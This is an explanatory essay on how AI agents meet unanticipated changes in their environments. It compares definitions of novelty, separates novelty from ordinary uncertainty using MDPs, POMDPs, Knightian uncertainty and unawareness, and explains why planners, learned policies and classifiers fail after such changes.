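Boult and colleagues conclude that a near-optimal agent can ignore a novelty with zero regret without performing worse, but could do better by updating its model when regret is positive. This criterion is similar to Langley's requirement that a change must degrade performance, but each counts some changes that the other excludes.

Suppose the sideways force on the cart is greater than 10, the force of the agent's own push. The pole will fall whatever the agent does. Performance collapses, but the regret is close to zero because the best available action would also have failed. Taken literally, the definition of a managed novelty includes this case.

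When the door in the grid is unlocked, the old policy still works, so under Langley's criterion the agent has nothing to detect. But if the unnecessary trip for the key takes eight steps and each step carries a penalty, the penalties for those steps count as regret, and an agent that aimed to reduce its regret would have a reason to look for the change.

Regret seems the better criterion for deciding when an agent should revise its behaviour, because it measures how much the agent could gain by doing so. It works less well for deciding when people need to know that something has gone wrong, partly because the calculation covers only the actions available to the agent. If a robot can stop and call for help, carrying on in a hopeless situation has positive regret because stopping would have led to a smaller loss, but the CartPole agent has no such option.

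### New to the agent or new in the environment?

All the definitions so far depend on what a particular agent has experienced. Molineaux and colleagues instead define novelty as the difference between two environments, without reference to any agent. On their view, a novelty does not happen at a point in time. The difference between chess and chess on a wider board would exist even if nobody had ever played either game.

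Suppose one delivery robot was trained in snow and another only in dry weather. When snow falls, the first completes more of its deliveries. Under an agent-relative definition, the first robot has met no novelty, so its success is no evidence of its ability to adapt. Under an environment-based definition, both robots faced the same change and the first did better. That comparison is enough for a company deciding which robot to send out tomorrow, but a researcher who wants to predict which would cope with the next surprise also needs to know what each had seen before.

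Molineaux and colleagues accept that agent-relative definitions can show how prepared an agent is for new challenges, even though such definitions make it hard to compare agents.

*NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024), a test environment for agents that plan, learn or do both, distinguishes a change to the environment from what is new to a given agent. It calls the change a transformation. Something is a novelty for an agent if the agent has not experienced it or cannot derive it from what it already knows. Suppose a transformation flips the layout of a grid so that everything on the left moves to the right. This is a novelty for an agent that navigates by assuming a fixed layout, but it may not be one for an agent that uses LiDAR to measure distances to nearby objects, because that agent was already navigating by its surroundings.

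With this vocabulary, two laboratories can apply the same flip and then ask separately which of their agents it is new to. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether "novelty" should refer to the change itself or to its being new to an agent. Agents with unequal preparation are still hard to compare in practice. Goel and colleagues recommend controlling for such differences and comparing an agent that handles novelty with one of similar capabilities that does not.

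They also distinguish novelty from relevance. The height of a lamp is a new concept to a robot vacuum cleaner, but it does not affect floor cleaning, so the robot does not need to adapt.

### Changes that break a strategy

*When Successful Strategies Fail*, the study of terminal agents, defines novelty relative to a strategy rather than an agent's whole history. It starts with a task and a recorded attempt that succeeded. That attempt relied on assumptions that were not in the instructions, such as that the agent could save a file in a directory called /workspace. A novelty is a change that makes one of these assumptions false, for example by making the directory read-only, while the instructions and the test for success stay the same.

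The researchers also check that the original reference solution fails in the changed environment and that an adapted solution succeeds. The first check removes harmless changes, and the second removes changes that make the task impossible, like the overpowering wind. The first check also removes most shortcuts, because the old solution usually still works when a task becomes easier.

This definition suits language-model agents, whose training data is too large for anyone to list everything they have encountered. The researchers don't need such a list, because they can identify the assumptions from a successful attempt. But a task may have several solutions, and an agent that saves its file somewhere else would never notice that /workspace had become read-only. In the study, the assumptions come from sample attempts by a single capable model, so another agent may have relied on different ones.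 Checking the old solution shows that the change blocks it, but not that another agent would have to adapt.

### A new region of an unchanged ocean

Langley's underwater vehicle is a hard case for these definitions. The vehicle leaves its familiar coast and enters a region with distorted sonar reflections, strong currents and a volcanic vent. Nothing in the ocean has changed, and the vent may be much older than the vehicle.

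On the environment-based view, the vehicle's journey from the coast to the vent involves no novelty if the environment is the whole ocean, because the ocean is the same before and after. A researcher could instead treat the coast and the vent region as two environments and describe the difference between them, or describe a scenario generator that used to start missions near the coast and now starts them near the vent. But if the vehicle makes the journey in a single mission, neither the rules nor the starting conditions have changed, so whether it counts as novelty depends on where the researcher draws the environment's boundary.

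On the agent-relative view, the vent clearly counts as novelty, because the states near it are very different from anything in the vehicle's record and its internal model does not cover them. Langley evidently agrees, since the vent is the main example of an agent whose expertise has become incomplete or incorrect. The case also fits the definition of novelty as a lasting shift, provided that "environment" means the surroundings in which the agent is currently acting. The read-only directory fits that definition only on the same reading, because it is read-only from the start of the attempt. Nothing changes while the agent is working, and the expectation that fails came from the agent's training.

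At first, the vehicle cannot tell whether it has entered unfamiliar water or the water has changed around it, because either would distort its sonar. If the ocean has changed everywhere, the vehicle should replace its sonar equations. If it has only entered a new region, it should keep the old equations for the journey home and add new ones for the area around the vent. It could find out which has happened by going back a short distance and checking whether the old equations work again.

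The environment-based view is still useful for testing such vehicles. An engineer can send two of them, one of which has visited a vent before, to the same place and compare the results. The agent-relative view then helps explain why one did better.

### The big world hypothesis

A vehicle that explores for long enough will also run out of memory for the places it has visited. The reinforcement learning researchers Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton have proposed the big world hypothesis. According to *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023), a talk summary published by the Canadian research institute Amii, the hypothesis states that in many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent. The agent then cannot represent the best policy, even with unlimited data.

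To such an agent, a world with fixed rules can seem to keep changing. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, give a formal version of this idea. They call an environment non-stationary with respect to an agent if the following quantity does not die away to zero, however long the agent runs:

I(next observation; all later observations | agent's memory)

The letter I stands for mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one thing from another. The quantity is above zero when the next observation would help predict the future beyond what the agent's memory allows. For an agent with a perfect record of the past, it might be zero, because everything useful has already appeared. An agent with limited memory has had to discard some of that useful information, so it keeps meeting information that is new to it.

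Suppose the vehicle regularly visits a hundred bays, none of which ever changes, but can store maps of only ten. It has to relearn most bays each time it returns, so an observer who saw only its prediction errors might think that the sea floor kept changing. If it could store all hundred maps, it would eventually have nothing left to learn.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the idea with Rule 110, a row of cells that update together. Each cell's next value depends only on its own current value and those of its two neighbours, and the rule never changes. But the agent sees only part of the row, and patterns from the hidden part keep moving into view. They trained neural networks to predict what would appear, and deeper networks made smaller errors.

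An agent in this position may do better if it never settles on a final answer. Sutton, Koop and Silver found in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* that a learner that keeps adjusting to its current situation can outperform any learner that converges on a fixed solution, even when the problem does not change. They showed this on a small artificial problem and with a program that plays Go.

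Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* that even a larger agent would face this problem. They model the agent as a computation running inside its environment, as a robot is part of the physical world, so the environment always has more capacity than the agent. In their setting, any agent that stops learning is suboptimal. However, they measure success by how well an agent keeps generating complex behaviour that it can learn to predict, and this goal rewards continued learning by design. An agent with a narrower goal may need to know very little about the world. The CartPole agent, for example, balanced its pole without learning anything, even when gravity was different.

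The hypothesis is a problem for definitions that depend on what an agent currently knows. If the vehicle has forgotten a bay and cannot derive its shape from the maps it has kept, the bay might count as a novelty on every visit. Boult and colleagues avoid this by separating the record of experience from memory. The bay is still in the record, so it is not a world novelty, and if the vehicle reports it as new, that is a faux novelty. The vehicle still has to relearn the bay, but it would be wrong to tell its operators that the sea floor had changed.

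### Should an agent report a harmless change?

An agent with one fixed task seems to have little reason to report a change that does not harm it. The case for reporting is stronger if the agent may later receive other tasks. Suppose the force of each push in CartPole has halved, but the agent still balances the pole without difficulty. Its next task is to stop a moving cart before it hits a wall. With half the braking force, the cart needs twice the distance to stop. An agent that still relied on the old value would brake too late, and it might not notice a problem until the cart hit the wall.

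*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect such problems. It proves that an agent with a guaranteed limit on its regret across a wide range of long tasks must encode a model of its environment in its policy, so training the agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model. The theorem applies to simple, fully observable environments and does not show that the agent uses its model to plan. But it suggests that the more tasks an agent must handle, the fewer errors in its model it can safely ignore.

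A harmless change can also be the start of a harmful one. In the CartPole experiment, performance stayed level as the push weakened, until the push could no longer overcome gravity. If a motor loses a little power every week, an agent that reports only drops in performance will not report the decline until the motor is nearly useless, although its prediction errors could have revealed it much earlier.

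The main argument against reporting every change is that there would be too many reports. Lamps, carpets and parked cars change all the time, and people would soon stop reading the reports. A narrower measure of dissimilarity would reduce the number, but the designer would have to decide in advance what could matter to later tasks, which is the kind of decision Boult and colleagues warn about.

An agent can avoid some of this conflict by deciding separately whether to update its model and whether to alert a person. When the push weakens, the agent can store the new value and keep balancing the pole, which takes very little work and prepares it for the task with the wall. It should interrupt its work or call for help only when the change affects what it is doing now, brings it close to a known limit, or could endanger people. A robot vacuum cleaner doesn't need to update its model or alert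 anyone when its owner buys a taller lamp, but a household robot that might have to change the bulb should at least record the new height.

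## How does novelty differ from ordinary uncertainty?

An agent that looks for changes in its environment will also meet many surprises that are not changes, such as dice showing three sixes in a row or a wheel slipping. Mohan and colleagues describe uncertainty as a characteristic of an environment and novelty as a change in the environment's characteristics.

For example, a robot delivers parcels in an office building whose floor is marked out in squares. Each command tells it to move to a neighbouring square, but on 10% of moves its wheels slip and it stays where it is. The designer has included this slip rate in the robot's internal model.

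A single slip is ordinary uncertainty, and the robot should try again. Even a run of slips can fit the model. Three slips in a row have a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, so a robot that makes a thousand moves a day should have about one such run every day.

Suppose a passer-by picks the robot up and puts it down in another corridor. The model gives this event no probability, so it isn't ordinary uncertainty. But it happens once, and afterwards the floor and the wheels work as before. Mohan and colleagues distinguish such an outlier from novelty, because a novelty persists. The robot needs to find out where it is, but it has no reason to revise its model. Boult and colleagues' tests do not require a change to last. They count even a transmission glitch as an observation novelty if it corrupts the picture of a familiar scene.

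Finally, suppose the cleaners switch to a new floor polish and the robot slips on 30% of its moves from then on. This is a novelty, although each slip looks like the old ones. Only their frequency has changed, but that can change what the robot should do. Say it can reach a certain desk in 20 moves over the polished floor or in 25 moves over carpet, where it never slips. At the old slip rate of 10%, the polished route takes 20/0.9, or about 22 moves on average, so it is better than the carpet. At the new rate it takes 20/0.7, or about 29 moves, so the robot should use the carpet.

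### What MDPs and POMDPs already cover

Researchers usually describe decisions under uncertainty with a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, a reward function and a probabilistic transition function, T. For a move from square 5 to square 6, the robot's transition function contains two entries:

T(square 6 | square 5, move) = 0.9

T(square 5 | square 5, move) = 0.1

"Markov" means that the current state contains everything in the past that helps to predict the next state. An MDP can therefore handle random outcomes, which were the only uncertainty in the comparison of the two routes.

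The robot may also be unsure which square it is in. Suppose it reads floor markers with a camera, and 5% of the time it misreads a 5 as a 6 or a 6 as a 5. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) handles this by adding an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation in each state. The agent then keeps a belief, a probability for every state it might be in. If the robot thinks squares 5 and 6 are equally likely and reads a 6, its probability for square 6 rises from 50% to 95%.

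Discovering a hidden part of the state is not a novelty either. In the Minecraft-based task that Mohan and colleagues used, the agent cannot see into some rooms at first. When it enters one and finds something useful, it has learned more about an environment that has not changed. But any lasting change to the observation function is a novelty, so a dirty camera that began to misread 20% of the markers would count as one.

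MDPs and POMDPs allow for slips, misread markers and unexplored rooms, but they treat their probabilities as fixed. Mohan and colleagues locate the assumption of an unchanging world in the transition function of an MDP, and in both the transition and observation functions of a POMDP. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows the usual terminology in calling an MDP stationary if the probabilities of next states and rewards stay the same over time, and non-stationary otherwise.

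An agent that learns by reinforcement doesn't need to know the probabilities in advance, but the standard algorithms still depend on those probabilities staying the same. Mohan and colleagues point out that these algorithms often make smaller adjustments as they gather more data. This makes sense if all the data describe the same world, but if the world changes later, the smaller adjustments make the agent slow to learn the new probabilities.

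Planning systems often make a similar assumption. When a plan fails, they check the current state and make a new plan with the same model. Mohan and colleagues note that this works if the model is accurate and the failure came from noise or a rare event. Replanning is therefore the right response to a slip or to the passer-by. But after the polish changes, the robot would keep choosing the polished floor, because its model would still predict a journey of 22 moves.

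### Putting the change inside the model

One objection threatens the whole distinction. The designer could have foreseen that the floor might become more slippery. Suppose the robot's model contains two hypotheses, a slip rate of 10% and a slip rate of 30%, and starts with a probability of 1% for the higher rate. The slip rate is now one more thing that the robot doesn't know, like the square it is standing in, and each move provides evidence about it. After one slip, Bayes' rule gives:

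P(30% rate | slip) = (0.01 × 0.3) / (0.01 × 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 0.003 / 0.102 ≈ 3%

Each slip triples the odds of the higher rate, since a slip is three times as likely under it. The odds start at 1 to 99, and three slips in a row raise them to 27 to 99, a probability of about 21%. Each successful move multiplies the odds by 7/9. If the slips continue at the new rate, the robot will eventually switch to the carpet, having coped with the new polish by ordinary calculation, without revising its model.

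*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) uses the same mathematics to describe agents whose parameters stay fixed after training and that adapt only through their input history. Such an agent behaves as if it started with a probability for each possible task and multiplied it by the probability of everything observed so far under that task.

Mohan and colleagues' account of novelty is hard to apply to the two-rate robot. They say that a change in the transition probabilities is a novelty, and the new polish changes those probabilities. But they also say that a novelty is a shift the agent is unprepared for, and this robot is prepared for the new polish.

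However, the calculation is flawed because it assumes the floor has always had one slip rate or the other. If the robot slips 100 times in 1,000 moves on the old polish, the probability it assigns to the higher rate falls below one in 10⁵⁰. When the cleaners then change the polish, the new evidence has to outweigh all the old evidence, so the robot needs nearly 800 more moves before it considers the two rates equally likely.

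The robot's earlier moves, though good evidence about the old floor, are misleading about the new one. Run and Ding's definition of non-stationarity covers changes over time that "alter which accumulated evidence remains valid for action". They add that old evidence becomes useful again if the earlier conditions return. So the objector has to give the robot's model both a list of possible slip rates and a rule for how one rate changes to another.

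### Models that allow for change

Choi, Yeung and Zhang, in *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, give a rule for how an environment changes with their hidden-mode Markov decision process (MDP). The environment has a few modes, each an MDP with its own transition and reward functions. The agent sees the state but not the mode, which switches at random with fixed probabilities. Their example is a lift that serves a morning rush, an evening rush and quiet periods. The controller cannot observe which mode it is in, but it can infer the mode from the calls it receives.

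For the delivery robot, the two modes would be the old polish and the new. Suppose each move carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a switch in either direction. Before each move, the robot then assigns a probability of at least one in a thousand to the higher slip rate, however long the floor has seemed normal, so it can respond to the new polish far sooner than the robot that assumed a constant rate.

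Choi and colleagues show that any hidden-mode process can be rewritten as a POMDP by treating each mode-state pair as one hidden state. For example, the probability of going from "old polish, square 5" to "new polish, square 6" is 0.001 × 0.9, or 0.0009. A lasting change in the world can therefore be represented as part of the hidden state, as the objector said.

The hidden-mode version is easier to learn. Choi and colleagues tested it on a traffic-light problem with 8 states, 3 modes and 2 actions. By their formulas, the hidden-mode model has 393 parameters and the equivalent POMDP has 1,152. On larger problems, their method could learn models with several hundred states and a few modes, while the POMDP method did not finish in a reasonable time.

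These savings come from assuming that the designer knows how many modes there are, that every mode has the same states and actions, and that the agent's actions don't affect the switching. Choi and colleagues say that learning in a changing environment is impossible if the changes have no regularity. *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses the same basic idea of hidden modes and random switching. One application is wireless networks, where interference and congestion come and go.

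Other researchers let the environment vary more freely. *NS-Gym* (2025), by Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, presents a set of simulated environments in which the transition function depends on parameters that a separate function updates over time. In one of them, Frozen Lake, an agent crosses slippery ice, and the chance that it moves in the intended direction changes, much as it does for the delivery robot. An experimenter can tell the agent the new value, tell it only that something has changed, or tell it nothing.

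Keplinger and colleagues also compare 11 earlier models of changing environments. In six, the agent is notified of the change, and eight put a bound on the change. In all 11, the change affects the rewards, the transition function or both, so none describes an agent that gains a new action or whose camera starts to misread markers more often.

A designer can also prepare for change without estimating how likely it is. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a finite list of POMDPs that differ only in their transitions and rewards, and searches for the policy with the best worst case. With both slip rates on the list, the delivery robot would always take the carpet, because its worst case there is 25 moves instead of 29. On days when the floor is normal, taking the carpet adds about three moves to each delivery.

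### A change outside every hypothesis

Now suppose a technician repairs the robot and connects the steering backwards, so that a command to go left takes it right. The robot has only its two hypotheses about slipping, and in both the steering works correctly, so reversed steering has a prior probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies this prior by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis. The product is always zero, so no amount of evidence can make the robot suspect its steering.

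The effect on the other two hypotheses depends on how the designer recorded the outcomes. If a move can only succeed or leave the robot where it was, a step in the opposite direction has zero probability under both slip rates. Bayes' rule then requires dividing zero by zero, so the updated probabilities are undefined. If the designer recorded only whether the robot reached the intended square, every reversed turn counts as a slip. After ten reversed turns, the robot assigns a probability of about 99.8% to the 30% slip rate and switches to the carpet, where its steering is also reversed.

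Statisticians call a problem M-closed if one of the models under consideration is true, and M-open if none of them is. In an M-open problem, Bayesian updating usually settles on the model that predicts the data best. That model's probability can approach 100% even though it is false, because updating only compares the available models with each other. For instance, if the true slip rate rose to 50%, the two-rate robot would become almost certain that the rate was 30%.

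The robot could notice that something was wrong by checking how well its best hypothesis predicts the data, not just which hypothesis is better. Even at a slip rate of 30%, ten failures in ten turns have a probability of about six in a million. This would strongly suggest that the model has left something out, but it would not show what was missing.

The objector can reply that the designer should have included reversed steering as well. That would cover this repair, but Boult and colleagues' argument about closed worlds would also apply to the longer list.

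A more promising reply is to add a catch-all hypothesis, "something else is wrong", with a prior of perhaps 1%. To update it after a failed turn, the robot needs to know how probable the failure would be if something else were wrong, and the hypothesis is too vague to determine that probability. The designer could choose a number by convention, for example by treating all outcomes as equally likely. The robot could then stop when the catch-all became probable enough. It still could not use the catch-all to plan a delivery, because the hypothesis does not predict which way the robot will go.

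### Knightian uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure with probabilities, from uncertainty, which they cannot. In his terms, the ordinary uncertainty about whether a wheel will slip is a risk. He used "uncertainty" only for cases where nobody can list the outcomes or put meaningful numbers on them, which writers now call Knightian uncertainty.

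*Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson et al., 2025) argues that the standard mathematics of machine learning leaves out Knightian uncertainty. The paper focuses mainly on reinforcement learning, where the usual Markov decision process (MDP) assumes that the agent will work in the same world it trained in. Researchers have relaxed this assumption in many ways, but the paper argues that nearly all of them still require someone to first describe in numbers how the world might differ. It makes the same criticism of Bayesian methods, which need a defined set of hypotheses before any calculation can start.

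One of their examples is the bounded-parameter MDP, in which the designer gives a range for each probability instead of a single value. A range of 5% to 35% for the slip rate would cover the new polish but not the reversed steering. Another is meta-learning, in which an agent trains on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to the next one. A robot that had trained on a hundred kinds of floor would soon identify which kind it was on and use a solution it had already learned. Lehman and colleagues argue that such training gives an agent no incentive to learn how to handle a problem unlike any in its training set.

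The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction. In a passage that Lehman and colleagues quote, he wrote that we may treat people as if they assigned numerical probabilities "to every conceivable event". But a person making a decision cannot conceive of every event that might happen. Before the wheel existed, nobody could have discussed the probability of its invention, because describing the wheel would have amounted to inventing it.

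It is hard to determine what a person can conceive of, but anyone can inspect the robot's explicit model and see that it contains two slip rates and nothing about reversed steering. The technician's employer might know that one repair in 500 involves a wiring mistake. Reversed steering would then be an ordinary risk with a known probability for the employer, but the robot could not use that probability unless somebody added the hypothesis to its model.

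A trained neural network gives an output for any input, including a probability for each action, so having a probability does not show that there are good grounds for it. Lehman and colleagues see no theoretical reason to expect a sensible output when the input is far from the training data. They imagine an agent that has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of the cap, and then finds an unknown species whose measurements resemble those of edible ones. The network may well classify the mushroom as food, but a careful agent would leave it alone.

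Knightian uncertainty and novelty overlap, but each can occur without the other. The new polish is a novelty for a robot that knows only the 10% rate, even though a cleaning company could easily have estimated the probability of the change. Conversely, someone choosing a career may face Knightian uncertainty about the next thirty years even if no rule of the world changes.

People can prepare for an event even if nobody can assign it a probability. Lehman and colleagues give the example of an aeroplane that carries more fuel than the trip requires. The extra fuel costs little on a normal flight and helps in many emergencies that nobody has to name beforehand. A limit on the delivery robot's speed would similarly reduce the damage from reversed steering, a slippery floor or a fault that nobody has thought of yet.

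### Unawareness

Decision theorists have a more exact account of what the robot lacks. In *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, Schipper defines unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. He shows that being unaware of an event can lead to different choices than believing it has probability zero, though some economists had suspected that the two were the same.

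The example is the purchase of a firm that might face a costly lawsuit. Under contract 1 the buyer would pay for the lawsuit, and under contract 2 the seller would. Contract 3 adds to contract 2 an extra payment from the buyer to the seller if no lawsuit happens. A buyer who gives the lawsuit a probability of zero is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2 but prefers 2 to 3, because the extra payment looks certain. A buyer who is unaware that a lawsuit is possible considers neither "there will be a lawsuit" nor "there will be no lawsuit", so this buyer gives no weight to the clauses about it and is indifferent between all three contracts.

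The robot's model can fall short in both of these ways. Its transition function has an entry of zero for the chance of arriving in the right-hand square after a command to go left. An engineer could make the model allow for reversed steering by changing some numbers. But suppose someone installs a ramp on which the robot can tip over. If the model describes the robot only by its square, it has no entry for a robot lying on its side, so the engineer has to add a variable.

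Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, make a similar distinction in their theory of growing awareness. Discovering a new action or consequence expands the decision maker's universe, whereas a decision maker who discovers a new link between a familiar action and a familiar consequence assigns some probability to an event that previously had none. Reversed steering is a new link, and the ramp brings a new consequence.

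Under their theory, adding a new possibility lowers the probabilities of the old ones proportionally, so the ratio between them stays the same. For example, the robot might assign a probability of 99% to a slip rate of 10% and 1% to a slip rate of 30%. If it then assigns 50% to a newly discovered fault, the old probabilities fall to 49.5% and 0.5%, which is still a ratio of 99 to 1. The rule does not determine how much probability the new hypothesis should receive.

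However, the robot should not always keep the same ratio between its confidence in each of the two slip rates. After ten reversed turns, it was almost certain that its wheels slipped on 30% of moves. Once it has the idea of reversed steering, it can explain the ten failures without any slipping, so its confidence in the higher slip rate should fall sharply. If it kept the old ratio, it would still wrongly favor the higher rate. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, also offer counterexamples to reverse Bayesianism and defend only a restricted version of it.

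Steele and Stefánsson define awareness broadly. An agent is aware of a possibility if it could take that possibility into account in its current decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. They imagine a conservationist who considers releasing a moth to eat an invasive cactus. The conservationist wonders whether the moth will eat the cactus but never considers that the moth might become a pest itself. People can understand a possibility and still fail to think of it when making a decision.

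This definition suits language-model agents better than a test of what their models contain. Such an agent could probably explain reversed steering if asked, so it has the concept. But if it doesn't consider reversed steering while the robot is driving into a wall, the agent is unaware of it in the sense that matters for the decision.

Steele and Stefánsson also argue that agents can predict that their awareness will grow, even though they cannot predict what they will become aware of. An engineer who has watched ten robots fail for unforeseen reasons has good grounds to expect an unforeseen failure in the eleventh. The engineer can therefore justify keeping a stop button within reach without listing the possible faults.

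Some versions of the MDP let an agent discover parts of the decision problem that it did not know about. *MDPs with Unawareness* (2010) describes decision makers who know that they are unaware of some actions and so have a reason to explore. In *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019), an agent learns of missing variables and actions from an expert's advice, and it reached optimal policies in problems with around a million states. Unlike the hidden-mode agent, these agents can add new actions or variables to their models. But the decision problem itself stays the same, so they do not have to work out when old knowledge has stopped being true.

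### Does the boundary lie in the world or in the model?

The floor polish example shows that both the environment and the agent matter. The rise in the slip rate is a fact about the building, with or without a robot. But, like the change of keys in the grid, it is a novelty only for an unprepared agent, here a robot whose model contains only the 10% rate. For a robot that has both rates and a rule for switching between them, it is ordinary uncertainty. This resolves the conflict between the two statements by Mohan and colleagues, because this kind of novelty requires both a change in the transition probabilities and an agent that is unprepared for it.

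A model can also be wrong without any change in the world. Suppose the designer wrote 10% by mistake and the robot has slipped on 30% of its moves since its first day. Its early predictions fail in the same way as they would after a change of polish. The difference is that the 10% figure was never true, so the robot can discard it. After a real change, it should keep the old figure in case the old polish comes back. (Under the big world hypothesis, an agent with too little memory may need to keep revising its model even in a fixed world.)

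In practice, the boundary is less sharp than the contrast between zero and non-zero probability suggests. If the robot started with a probability of one in a billion for the higher slip rate, its model would technically include the new polish. But the robot would have to slip 19 times in a row before the two rates became about equally likely. For most purposes, it is as unprepared as a robot whose prior was zero.

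A designer can turn any particular novelty into ordinary uncertainty by foreseeing it, but the distinction still matters because an agent has to respond to the two differently. It can deal with ordinary uncertainty by calculating within its model. To deal with a novelty, it has to recognise that calculation is no longer enough, then change the model or get help from someone who can.

### Related terms

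Several related terms come from research on classifiers. Unfamiliar insects in a field sample belong to unseen classes, and so does a new disease in medical images, an example from Holder and colleagues. "Out-of-distribution input" is a broader term, because it also covers a badly blurred picture of a familiar disease if the picture is unlike anything in the training data.

Covariate shift and concept drift concern many inputs instead of one. Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs that leaves the right answer for each input the same. Concept drift, in its strict sense, is a change in the right answer for the same input, though some authors use the term for any change in the statistics of a data stream.

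These terms describe inputs and labels, so they can miss a change that appears only when an agent acts. After the faulty repair, every picture from the robot's camera looks normal and every command is one it has given many times before, but the only thing that has changed is which picture follows a command.

The table assumes that the robot also uses its camera to judge whether the floor ahead is slippery.

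| Term | Meaning | Example | Is it a novelty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | An unexpected, lasting change in the environment | A repair reverses the robot's steering | Yes |
| Outlier | A rare event that does not become a pattern | A passer-by carries the robot to another corridor | No, because it does not last |
| Out-of-distribution input | An input unlike the training data | Steam from a kettle blurs one picture | Only if such inputs become a lasting feature |
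| Unseen class | A category that was absent from training | The building lays rubber matting for the first time | Yes, if the agent is unprepared and the class remains |
| Covariate shift | A new mix of inputs with the same right answers | The robot moves to the night shift, and most pictures are now dim | Yes, if the agent is unprepared and the shift lasts |
| Concept drift | New right answers for the same inputs | A new coating looks like the old polish but grips well | Yes, if the agent is unprepared and the drift lasts |

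## Why do unanticipated changes make deployed agents fail?

A change makes an agent fail only if the agent's behaviour depends on something that is no longer true. Holder and colleagues report that some agents in the SAIL-ON tests coped with a novelty despite having no means of adapting, because their methods did not rely on the details that had changed. More typically, the performance of such agents fell and did not recover. How an agent fails depends partly on whether its assumptions are stored in a written model or in the weights of a neural network.

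### A planner repeats a plan that cannot work

Suppose a planning program controls the agent in the grid with the two keys. Its model contains the rule that the yellow key opens the door. A plan is valid in a model if the model allows each action when its turn comes and the last action leads to a goal state. After the change of keys, the agent does the following:

1. It finds a valid plan: fetch the yellow key, walk to the door, unlock it, walk to the goal.
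2. It follows the plan as far as the door and tries the key, but the door stays locked.
3. It notes that the door is still locked and makes a new plan from where it stands.
4. According to the model, an agent at a locked door with the yellow key only has to unlock it, so the new plan is to unlock the door and walk to the goal.
5. The door stays locked, and the agent goes back to step 3.

The search works properly, because every plan is correct according to the model. A faster computer would only find the same plan sooner. As with the delivery robot on the new floor polish, replanning does not correct the faulty model. A designer can limit the number of attempts so that the agent eventually stops, but this does not unlock the door.

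One wrong rule can make the whole task fail. The agent would only need to correct that rule, since it already knows where the blue key is and how to carry it.

### A learned policy has no rule to correct

A learned policy fails at the same door for a different reason. A policy network turns each observation into a probability for each action. Training has made "unlock" almost certain when the agent stands at the door with the yellow key. When the door fails to open, the observation doesn't change, so the network outputs the same probabilities.

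An agent whose weights stay fixed will never learn from an unanticipated change. Balloch says this is normal for deployed networks, because developers treat deployment as test time and prevent the model from learning. For example, researchers found a strategy that beat the Go program KataGo in 14 of 15 games, and KataGo did not adapt to it. Developers can retrain a network later, but they first need data from the changed environment. Balloch notes that the deployed system has to perform badly there while it collects that data.

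Even an agent that keeps learning has to find the new solution. The old actions no longer earn a reward, so learning gradually makes them less likely, but the lack of reward doesn't show the agent that it needs the blue key. If the solution needs three particular actions in a row, and the policy takes each of them 1% of the time, the agent will complete the sequence about once in a million tries. The odds improve as the old actions become less likely.

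Balloch measured how long this takes by training agents on a task, changing the environment without notice, and counting the steps until an agent reached 95% of the maximum performance on the new task. Balloch compared ordinary proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method used in the first grid experiment, with ten versions that add a way of exploring, such as random noise in the network's weights. The table gives the average recovery time in millions of steps.

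| Change | Ordinary PPO | Fastest version | Slowest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 1.50 | 0.97 | 1.58 |
| Safe lava becomes deadly | 2.56 | 0.90 | 7.58 |
| Solid but safe walls become deadly lava | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| The thighs of a simulated walker double in length | 3.40 | 1.66 | 5.18 |
| Deadly lava becomes harmless | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

At one step per second, a robot would need more than 17 days to take 1.5 million steps. These averages understate the problem because they include only the runs that mastered both the old task and the new one, and so leave out any run that never recovered.

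In the last row, where lava becomes harmless, an agent can reach a steady level of performance almost at once without noticing the change, because the old route still works. One exploration method recorded the minimum of about 20,000 steps even though it did not consistently find the shortcut across the lava.

Balloch also calculated a single score by averaging the final reward on the old task with the mean reward during recovery. Ordinary PPO scored 0.97 when lava became harmless, 0.77 when the keys changed and 0.74 when lava became deadly. If an agent earned the full reward of 1 before the keys changed, a score of 0.77 means it averaged only 0.54 during recovery.

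Agents that learn a model of the environment did better in a separate set of tests, though Balloch ran each only three times. Dreamer practises inside a neural network that predicts what will happen next, and WorldCloner uses readable rules for the same purpose. Both adapted to the change of keys sooner than PPO. When lava became harmful, both recovered fully, but PPO did not return to maximum performance.

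### A classifier must choose a class it knows

Many agents rely on a classifier to tell them what they are looking at. The network gives each known class k a score, ℓ_k. Dietterich sets out the usual formula for turning the scores into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(ℓ_k) / Σ exp(ℓ_j), where the sum covers every known class j

Suppose a delivery robot classifies floors as tile, wood or carpet, and a picture of one floor gets scores of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax formula converts these scores to probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The robot then reaches a sheet of wet plastic, which resembles none of the three, and the scores are −8, −9 and −10. The probabilities are the same as before because the formula depends only on the differences between the scores.

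The classifier's probabilities always add up to 100% over the known classes, so it can't assign any probability to "none of these". The robot therefore treats the plastic as tile and drives onto it at its usual speed for tile. If the classifier passes on only the word "tile", the rest of the software gets no sign that anything was unusual, and even a planner with a perfect model of tile would plan for the wrong floor.

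### Small errors take the agent further from what it knows

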